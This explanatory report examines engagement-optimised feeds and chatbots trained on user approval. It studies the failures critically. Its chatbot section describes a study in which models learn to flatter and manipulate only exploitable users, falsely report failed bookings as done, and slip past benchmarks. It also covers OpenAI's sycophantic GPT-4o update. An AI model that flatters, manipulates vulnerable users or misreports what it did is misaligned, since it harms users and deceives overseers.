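Allcott and colleagues then estimated that people would use these apps 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31%, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than the 22-minute reduction from the limits because using an app less today also weakens the habit tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how fast habits fade. The participants had also volunteered for the study at the start of the pandemic, and surveys had guided them through choosing their limits.

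The paid group scored higher on an index of wellbeing, but the clear gains were in concentration and avoiding distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant, so the estimate doesn't mean that 31% of use is harmful. The experiment is good evidence against treating hours of use as a measure of what people want, but much weaker evidence that fewer hours improve their lives.

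It also gives some support to the assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that people foresee how long they will use an app. Participants who received neither treatment underestimated their use over the next three weeks by only about 4%. In June 2026 the three economists repeated their estimate, giving it as about one-third of social media use, in the Brookings policy brief *Digital addiction*. The brief relies on the same 2020 experiment, which did not count time on TikTok.

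### What the feed promotes and what users ask for

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the tweets Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

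The table gives the difference between the engagement-based list and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

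Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the site. Time spent and stated preference therefore conflicted for political tweets, but across all tweets the ranking gave users slightly more of what they said they wanted. Readers felt happier as well as angrier.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the twenty or so they had rated. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. A platform that followed stated preferences could therefore give people calmer feeds that challenge them less. However, each pool had only about twenty tweets,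 half of them chosen for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to select.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds in September and October 2024 for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the paper behind the survey of 715 X users described earlier. Users' stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranking amplified.

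Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain this. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to matched much less, probably because people reply to argue. In the weights that X published in August 2026, a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like, so replies could still be having this effect. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because only 149 participants supplied the engagement data and replies made up under 7% of it. In a second sample, the ranking was slightly aligned with Republicans' values and misaligned with Democrats'.

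Neither audit measured wellbeing.

### When a wellbeing goal becomes a count of behaviour

YouTube originally suggested videos that attracted clicks. A viewer looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on a promising title and find someone in a bedroom talking about the match. In 2012 the company began to favour videos that increased the total time people spent watching. YouTube said at the time that more viewing signalled that viewers were "happier with the content they've found".

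When YouTube began ranking videos by watch time instead of clicks, views immediately fell by 20%, but the change later increased retention, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper reviews public evidence and the experience of staff from seven platforms. Watch time was a better proxy than clicks because a misleading title no longer helped a video if the viewer left after ten seconds, but it still only measured what viewers did. In YouTube's 2021 account of its recommendation system, its engineer Cristos Goodrow acknowledged this weakness, describing how he had stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

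In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that using social media to connect with people we care about can be good for wellbeing, while passive reading and watching may not be. He said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

Engineers could not observe whether an interaction was meaningful, so they scored what people did. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, a like was worth one point, a reshare without text five, and a substantial comment thirty. As with the two posts scored under X's weights, an accusation against a politician could outscore a family photo, because thirty insults earned the same score as thirty messages of congratulation.

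The documents included warnings from Facebook's own researchers that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. The *Washington Post* later reported that the researchers had found something similar among posts that drew the angry-face reaction. Facebook had once counted that reaction for as much as five likes, but reduced its weight to zero in 2020. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal analysis from 2019 in which posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on Facebook's own scale. In response to the 2021 reports, the company said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it changed its ranking and that the change did not cause them. That answers the charge that Facebook divided society, but not the narrower charge that its formula rewarded posts its designers had not meant to promote.

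Facebook tested whether the change improved wellbeing in a 2018 survey of 100,000 people, described by Cunningham and colleagues. The survey compared users of the new ranking with a group that had kept the old one for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing. A survey that large would usually detect an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations if the groups were equal in size, or about 0.04 if only 5% of the respondents were in the comparison group. So any average benefit was probably very small. Another test that year found a 0.5% increase in the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook, though satisfaction with a product is different from wellbeing.

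By 2021 Facebook had stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would again treat political posts from accounts people follow more like other content. Meta does not publish all its current weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 2018 formula is left in 2026.

Facebook's 2018 formula was an example of causal Goodhart. Zuckerberg cited research on relationships with friends, but his engineers had data on actions such as commenting. Even if contact with friends improves wellbeing, comments don't necessarily do so.

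### How YouTube uses surveys

In late 2017 Arab News reported that YouTube had begun that January to base its recommendations partly on users' own judgements, collected through a large, continuing survey, as well as on their behaviour. Jim McFadden, an engineer at the company, had the idea after watching a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace. He thought the speech was very good, but YouTube's data did not record how much he had liked it. The company asked nearly 10% of users to rate videos they had recently watched, from "one of the best" to "one of the worst".

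By 2021 YouTube was asking for one to five stars. It counted time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gave the video four or five. Most people never rate most videos, so engineers fill in the missing ratings in several steps:

1. They collect answers from the viewers who respond.
2. They train a model to predict those answers from data such as what each viewer has watched and liked.
3. They keep some answers out of the training and check the model's predictions against them.
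4. They use the model to predict how every viewer would rate each video, and feed the predictions into the ranking with clicks, watch time and other signals.

A random survey has an advantage over likes because a small number of very active users supply most likes. But the check in the third step covers only people who answered the survey. If viewers who ignore surveys are more tired or more dissatisfied than those who respond, the model could be wrong about them and still pass the check.

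These predictions are also imprecise. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they account for about 4% of the variation in those answers. They can still be useful for ranking. Suppose a system picks the video with the highest predicted rating from a set of 100 videos, and both predictions and ratings follow bell curves. On average, the chosen video's prediction will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and its actual rating about 0.5 above. With perfect predictions, the gain in actual rating would be five times as large.

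The surveys' effect depends on how YouTube combines them with viewing time. Suppose, for illustration, that a ranking multiplied the minutes someone would watch a video by the probability that they would give it four or five stars. A 60-minute video with a 30% chance of such a rating would score 18, and a 15-minute video with a 90% chance would score 13.5. The longer, less satisfying video would rank higher even though the formula included satisfaction.

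YouTube's executives have acknowledged that optimising for satisfaction also has limits. A viewer may sincerely rate a film claiming the moon landing was faked as one of the best they have seen, and the system would then recommend it more widely. The company therefore has human raters judge whether channels and videos are authoritative or "borderline", trains models on those judgements, and demotes borderline videos. Satisfaction surveys don't measure authoritativeness, so YouTube has to defend this standard on other grounds.

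As of 2026, YouTube says on its help pages that its system aims to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction", and it lists survey responses among the signals. A YouTube employee also tied this goal to retention, explaining in Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work* that the company maximises long-term satisfaction "so viewers keep coming back".

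Outsiders can see the survey questions when they appear, and a 2019 technical paper by YouTube's researchers describes how predicted answers enter the ranking. But the help pages don't give the weights, and in 2017 YouTube was not releasing satisfaction data for individual videos, so outsiders can't check whether a video that people regret watching ranks below one they are glad they watched. Someone could also give five stars to every video in an evening and still wish they had gone to bed, so asking about one video reveals little about a viewer's life.

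### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

In 2020, Facebook weighed users' judgements of posts against how much people used the platform. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) described the episode using internal documents and interviews. Facebook had asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would rate as bad for the world and moved those posts lower in people's feeds.

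The first version worked as intended, but people opened Facebook less often. The company calls each opening a session, and executives closely watched the number of sessions. The team's summary called the results good except for the decrease in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. Users saw more objectionable posts than under the first version, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved the second version.

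Facebook's spokesman replied that the company never changed the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the reporters had no authority over such decisions. Even if both points are true, they don't change what happened in the test. The team could reduce "bad for the world" posts only as far as the effect on sessions allowed, so engagement still limited what the team could do, even though it was no longer the team's goal.

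The limit may also have been too strict, because short tests can exaggerate how much engagement a change loses. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook removed some quality measures from the feeds of a random group, those users saw about 0.4% more posts after one month but were less active than other users after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered within three months. Facebook couldn't tell from a short test whether its lost sessions would have come back in the same way. If so, it weakened the change unnecessarily; otherwise, it had to choose between its users' judgement and its own growth.

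Another reason for caution about the survey is that former Facebook employees have claimed the company picked this question because the answers agreed with its existing measures of misinformation. Staff who wanted to demote certain posts could then cite users' opinions as the reason. The question was also about the world rather than the person answering, and a post can be bad for the world without harming its reader. The published reports end with Facebook's approval of the weaker version in 2020, so they do not show whether it is still in use in 2026.

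### What ranking experiments have found

Instead of choosing a new objective to replace engagement, a company could remove ranking altogether. In 2020 researchers gave random groups of Facebook and Instagram users mostly chronological feeds. Over three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. But the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, partly because removing the normal ranking also removed the quality measures that the company had added to it.

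Ranking by signals other than engagement has usually succeeded when the goal was narrow. In a 15-day test at Facebook, ranking posts partly by whether users were predicted to call them "worth your time" reduced views of misinformation in political content by 12%. In another test, reported in 2022, engineers used people's dismissals of posts to predict what users would dislike. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of inflammatory viral posts fell by 8–10%. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that predicted survey answers were also associated with better long-term retention, though they could point to no clear public evidence.

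More recent work suggests that such changes need not reduce engagement. Milli and colleagues cite a study by Piccardi and colleagues in which researchers moved posts hostile to political opponents lower in people's Twitter feeds. Users liked and shared as much as before. That is encouraging for a company worried about its business, but likes and shares don't measure wellbeing.

None of the large ranking experiments has changed general wellbeing much. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that effects on broad outcomes such as wellbeing and polarisation are typically smaller than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. One participant in their workshop concluded that "a narrow scope works", since a platform can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers more easily than it can make them happier.

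One reading is that ranking matters little to people's lives. This is quite plausible for the average user over a few months, because work, health and family matter far more than the order of posts. But small average effects can still matter across a large platform, or hide serious harm to a few people. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most people but not for someone with an eating disorder.

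These experiments also miss some of the ways a ranking could affect people. If Facebook gives one user in a hundred a kinder feed, publishers still write for the other ninety-nine and the user's friends behave almost as before, so the test provides little evidence of what people would post if everyone's feed rewarded something different. Assigning whole communities to different rankings could capture more of these effects, but it would leave far fewer independent units to compare.

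### The trials over addictive design

Courts in the United States have now considered whether the design of these products harms people. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, sued Meta and Google. On 25 March 2026 the jury found the companies negligent in the design of their platforms. It also found that they knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused substantial harm (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). The jury awarded $6 million and held Meta responsible for 70% (KIOS, 2026, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*). The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that case mainly concerned child predators.

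Meta argued that Kaley's turbulent home life contributed to her difficulties. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media, and that she had watched its endless feed of short videos for only about a minute a day on average. Her lawyers had to prove only that the platforms were a substantial factor, not the sole cause.

The verdict adds less to what is known about engagement objectives than one might expect. Duffy lists no finding on whether either company set targets for time spent. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, the lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, and the court told jurors to disregard the content Kaley saw, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post. But a ranking objective affects users mainly by determining which content they see. A company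 could switch off autoplay and make every feed finite while still training its ranking system to maximise minutes watched.

A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The case was the first of more than 1,500 similar cases to go to trial. Its outcome does not decide the others, though repeated losses could cost the companies billions of dollars and force them to change their products.

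Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document, quoted in another lawsuit, in Massachusetts, about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of users turned the setting on themselves, but 35% left it on when Meta made it the default. A court order that changed a default setting could therefore reach many more people than one that added an optional one. But an internal Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by only 2% and had no effect on general wellbeing.

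## What happened when chatbots were trained on user approval?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People had liked it in tests. Three days after completing the release, the company began to withdraw it because it flattered users and agreed with things it should have questioned. Two earlier experiments, one with real users of a companion app and one with simulated users, had shown parts of the problem.

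### Companions trained for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described how the company used its users' behaviour to choose the bots' replies. They started with GPT-J, an open language model they had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. They then trained a small reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. The labels were free because the app's logs already recorded where each conversation ended. When someone sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest.

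The researchers trained a second reward model to predict whether the user would accept a reply rather than press the button for a different one. They trained a third to predict whether the user would both accept the reply and do what the first model predicted. Each version of the chatbot served a separate group of new users for thirty days. The table compares these versions with the same chatbot without a reward model. Retention means using the app on the thirtieth day after a person's first conversation.

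| The reward model predicts that the user will | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Irvine and colleagues report an uncertainty of about 4.5 points for each retention figure, so the combined version's lead over the second may be due to chance, but its lead over the first probably isn't. They don't explain the difference. All three versions reduced requests for another reply by about 8 or 9%, so fewer irritating replies can't fully explain it.

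Irvine and colleagues' paper is useful evidence that time spent and return visits are different, and that a company can train a chatbot for either. It doesn't report whether users were better off. They assume that people who find a bot captivating will talk for longer and come back, and they treat engagement and entertainment as the purpose of such a bot. The paper is also a company's account of its own product, with a few of the numbers replaced by an "X".

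Irvine and colleagues planned to turn the method into a "fly-wheel", in which they would keep retraining both the chatbot and the reward model on new conversations. Meta later built a similar loop for its AI characters.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Chai's users could give feedback on a reply only by rating it, staying or leaving. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a chatbot would learn from thumbs-up ratings if some users gave them to harmful replies. The study used simulated users because experimenting on real ones would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

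The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users in conversations about personal problems, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and political opinions, and rated each conversation positive or negative. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

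A chatbot began behaving harmfully within a few rounds of training when every simulated user gave feedback it could exploit. It encouraged users in habits they were struggling with, agreed with extreme political views, and claimed that failed bookings had gone through. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Few real people would reward all of this, so Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of users in the personal-problem conversations exploitable. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave harmful replies only to them.

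A hypothetical example with invented numbers illustrates why training on user approval can lead a chatbot to manipulate only exploitable users. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of an honest reply and 20% approve of a manipulative one. Among the 2% of users who are exploitable, 30% approve of the honest reply and 90% approve of the manipulative one.

| How the chatbot behaves | Average approval |
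|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 79.0% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 21.4% |
| Manipulative only with the 2% | 80.2% |

The third chatbot scores best. A company comparing it with the first in an A/B test would see approval rise by 1.2 points, and a reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect to find only two harmful ones.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often did not reveal the harmful behaviour, because the trained models scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores did not differ. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, the chatbot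 stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so it's weak evidence of anything like intent. But the finding suggests that developers should not take a model's stated concern for users as a sign that its training went well.

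The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does so in a real product. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users exploitable, and the descriptions of those users hinted that they were gullible or dependent. The result held when the researchers removed the hints of gullibility, but a real chatbot would have to pick up much fainter cues. The most realistic part is the assumption that a few people in a large population approve of replies that harm them.

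### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and OpenAI updated it several times over the following year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company made these updates and what went wrong with the one it completed on 25 April 2025.

OpenAI trains its updates with several reward signals. These cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes what the model learns. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data.

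Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two changes to a chatbot's reward can together make a soothing reply outscore a candid one, even if neither does so alone and the primary signal stays the same. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal gives the candid reply 2.0 points and the soothing one 1.8. A new thumbs signal adds 0.55 to the candid reply and 0.70 to the soothing one, which leaves the candid reply ahead by 2.55 to 2.50. Another change, tested separately, adds 0.1 to the soothing reply, and the candid one still leads by 2.0 to 1.9. With both changes, the soothing reply leads by 2.60 to 2.55. OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

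The company then checked the update in several ways:

1. **Offline evaluations.** Tests on fixed sets of questions, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
2. **A/B tests.** The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use.
3. **Hands-on testing.** Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model said that it felt slightly off.

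OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among the checks that could stop a release. A few testers were uneasy about the update, but its metrics were good, so OpenAI released it.

The first two checks were less reassuring than they seemed. The offline evaluations didn't cover the fault. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just used in training, whereas the testers judged by a different standard. A good A/B result was therefore to be expected whether or not the model had improved. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, a flattering model will get more thumbs-ups, however many users take part.

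OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Over the weekend, it found that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger, encouraging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions, as well as paying compliments. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

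In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That would correct for people who like a reply at first and regret it a week later, but not for people whose standards the chatbot has changed in the meantime, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues found with longer horizons. In the later account, the company also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good, which would in effect give expert testers a veto.

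### What employees told reporters

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It matches OpenAI's account of the main events but adds details the company had left out.

Engineers had made many candidate versions and chosen the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI lists patterns of use among the things it measures, but reports only that users liked the model.

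The sources also differ on the warning. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The employees describe a much more specific warning than OpenAI does, but both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

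The accounts also differ on how much the withdrawal fixed. OpenAI called the restored version more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a late-March update called GG, and Altman himself had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. The company went back no further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI had also relied on user approval before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025), Jonathan Low's blog repost of a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between answers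 from two models. People who worked on the model said that some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make it unsafe, but that the engineers carried on because users liked the results.

### What the update is evidence of

The episode is good evidence that approval data can favour flattery. OpenAI named user feedback as a likely contributor despite having an obvious commercial reason not to. The *Times* reports that the teams who examined HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But the update combined several changes, and OpenAI has not published results from tests that remove one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Controlled trials of sycophantic chatbots and ratings data from Anthropic's Claude test the link between approval and flattery more directly.

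The episode doesn't show that OpenAI wanted to harm anyone. Its Model Spec already ruled out sycophancy, and Fortune quotes a passage saying that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". OpenAI also withdrew the update within days, although this did some damage to its reputation. The problem was that the numbers the company used in training and in choosing a version didn't match its written aim. A fairer criticism is that the company still had no test for sycophancy, even though staff had warned about the risk. According to the *Times*, its competitor Anthropic had had one since 2022.

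User ratings can still be useful. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and a developer who ignored such ratings would miss many ordinary failures, such as wrong answers or misunderstood questions. Chai's users gave 84% of rated messages the maximum of four stars, so a top rating did little to distinguish one message from another. A reward model that targeted at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, while one that targeted four stars had no clear effect. This result measures engagement rather than quality, but it suggests that bad ratings may carry more information than good ones. A developer could use bad ratings to find faults without training a model to seek praise.

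The flattery's effect on people is much harder to establish. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Many of these people talked to it for weeks or months, but HH was the default for only a few days, so that update can't explain most of the cases. Earlier and later versions of GPT-4o may have contributed. OpenAI and others argue that nobody knows how far chatbots cause such crises or how many of these people would have become ill anyway, and a collection of cases without a comparison group can't settle either question.

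OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates don't measure how many people the chatbot harmed, but they show how many could be in difficulty without it showing in an average rating.

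The flattery in HH came to light quickly because almost everyone could see it. One user asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. If the model had learned to flatter only the 2% of users most open to it, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the other users would have seen no flattery to complain about.

### What return visits can show

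OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks. It says that OpenAI also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, which it treats as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful. The company argues that its interests match its users' because people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want it to do more for them and will keep subscribing.

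The reasoning is partly persuasive. A fixed subscription gives a company no direct reason to prolong a conversation, because each extra message uses computing power and brings in no revenue. OpenAI says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, which an engagement-driven platform would be unlikely to say. Chai's results also suggest that it matters whether a company measures conversation length or return visits, since the replies that prolonged conversations most were the least effective at bringing people back.

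The argument is weaker for companies funded by advertising, because they earn more when people come back more often and stay longer. OpenAI was also working on advertising. In December 2025 Altman told staff to delay it, along with other projects, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

Return visits are most informative when they fall. If people who used a chatbot for homework or email stop opening it, they have probably found it useless or found something better. But OpenAI's point about time also applies to visits. Someone who gets help preparing for a difficult conversation with their boss has less reason to come back once they've had it. The company could answer that people have many tasks and will return to a tool that handled the last one well. That is plausible for lab results or travel plans, but less so for a user who keeps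 asking whether their partner still loves them, because a good answer might end their visits.

If the four employees are right, HH is the best real example of the problem. Its users came back more often, and OpenAI withdrew it because it was bad for them. Some of the increase may have come from real improvements in the same update, such as better memory. Even so, the return rate did not reveal the fault, and it gave OpenAI a reason to release HH.

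An average return rate also does not show who is returning. Suppose 40 of every 100 users open a chatbot on a given day, and a new version raises the number to 42. Everyone may have become slightly more likely to open it, perhaps because it now handles spreadsheets. Or 96 users may be behaving as before while the other four have gone from opening it every second day to every day. Both changes produce a 5% rise, and to tell them apart a company would need to look at individual patterns of use and at what people came back for.

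OpenAI's other criterion, whether people did what they came to do, would be a better measure for most tasks, but OpenAI doesn't explain in its statement how it assesses this. Software can check whether a booking was made, but if someone comes for reassurance, a soothing answer meets the criterion.

The statement did announce some changes that would reduce use or approval if they worked. ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions. If a user asked whether to leave their boyfriend, it would help them think the question through instead of answering it.

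### GPT-5 and the complaints of coldness

OpenAI launched GPT-5 three days later, on 7 August, describing it as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. The same day, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint when OpenAI's staff took questions on Reddit. One user wrote that the upgrade had killed off someone they had come to appreciate as a friend.

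OpenAI reversed the decision within a day. Altman said in a post that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that the company would "watch usage" to decide how long to offer it (quoted in Willison, 2025). He later admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg, 2025).

The protests don't prove that GPT-4o was good or bad for the people who missed it, since people can grieve for a harmful relationship as well as a good one. Some also had a practical reason to miss it, because its style suited their creative work better. A colder chatbot isn't necessarily healthier, because a distressed person may stop reading a reply that sounds like a leaflet. Experts consulted by the *Times* thought GPT-5 was safer, and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford found that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But the company had made the new model less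 validating, and customers approved of it less, as one would expect if they had been rewarding validation with their approval.

The commercial pressure soon returned. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a "Code Orange" to all staff in October. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo listed goals that included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This target doesn't prove that OpenAI had returned to the methods of April, because a company can meet such a goal by attracting new customers without making anyone more dependent. But it did make the amount of use a goal, two months after a statement that put finishing the user's task first.

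In December Altman declared a "code red" as Google's models improved. In a memo described in the *Journal* article that Low reposted, he asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and to top rankings such as LM Arena. People inside the company credited those signals with a large increase in daily users. Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach, and the company had adjusted its training so that user feedback wouldn't count for too much. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances that feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. This approach therefore differs from the April update in how much weight approval gets and how many checks surround it, neither of which outsiders can observe.

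OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had built what people liked about it into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The 0.1% figure understates how many people would have preferred GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, who had to select it themselves. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated that 0.1% could still mean about 100,000 people a day. Some of them tried to recreate the model on their own computers.

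The warmth settings let adults choose the model's tone, so OpenAI doesn't impose one personality on hundreds of millions of people. They also turn what a user likes into an instruction that persists across conversations. A user who wants a friendlier tone for drafting stories and one who wants a companion that never disagrees may both choose the same setting. OpenAI has to make the model warmer without making it more agreeable, but users might give a thumbs-up for either quality.

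### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) still presents growth in use as good news, describing more frequent use and a wider range of tasks as a sign that adoption is deepening. The wider range is more reassuring than the higher frequency, since someone who brings a chatbot many kinds of problem is less likely to be repeating one worry. OpenAI has also set targets for user numbers and missed one of them, a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

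OpenAI has begun to present low use by teenagers as a good result. In October 2026 it released its first figures on how long they spend with ChatGPT, described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), a Greek trade-press report. Teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours without a break. The average shows little about the heaviest users, and even a share below 2% could include tens of thousands of people, since nearly 1.2 million teenagers used just one of ChatGPT's learning tools in a single week.

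OpenAI adds that over 80% of people with sessions longer than three hours had made at least one request related to learning. One such request in three hours is a low threshold, and the figure doesn't show what the rest of the session was about.

The figures also cover the break reminders that OpenAI introduced in August 2025. In nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where one appeared, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. Many people who have been chatting for a long time are about to stop anyway, so this doesn't show how many stopped because of the reminder. If 40% would have stopped in those five minutes without it, the reminder changed the behaviour of fewer than one in ten. OpenAI could measure the effect by leaving the reminder off for a random group of users, the same kind of A/B test it already runs to see which model users prefer.

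## Do people end up better off with the chatbots they prefer?

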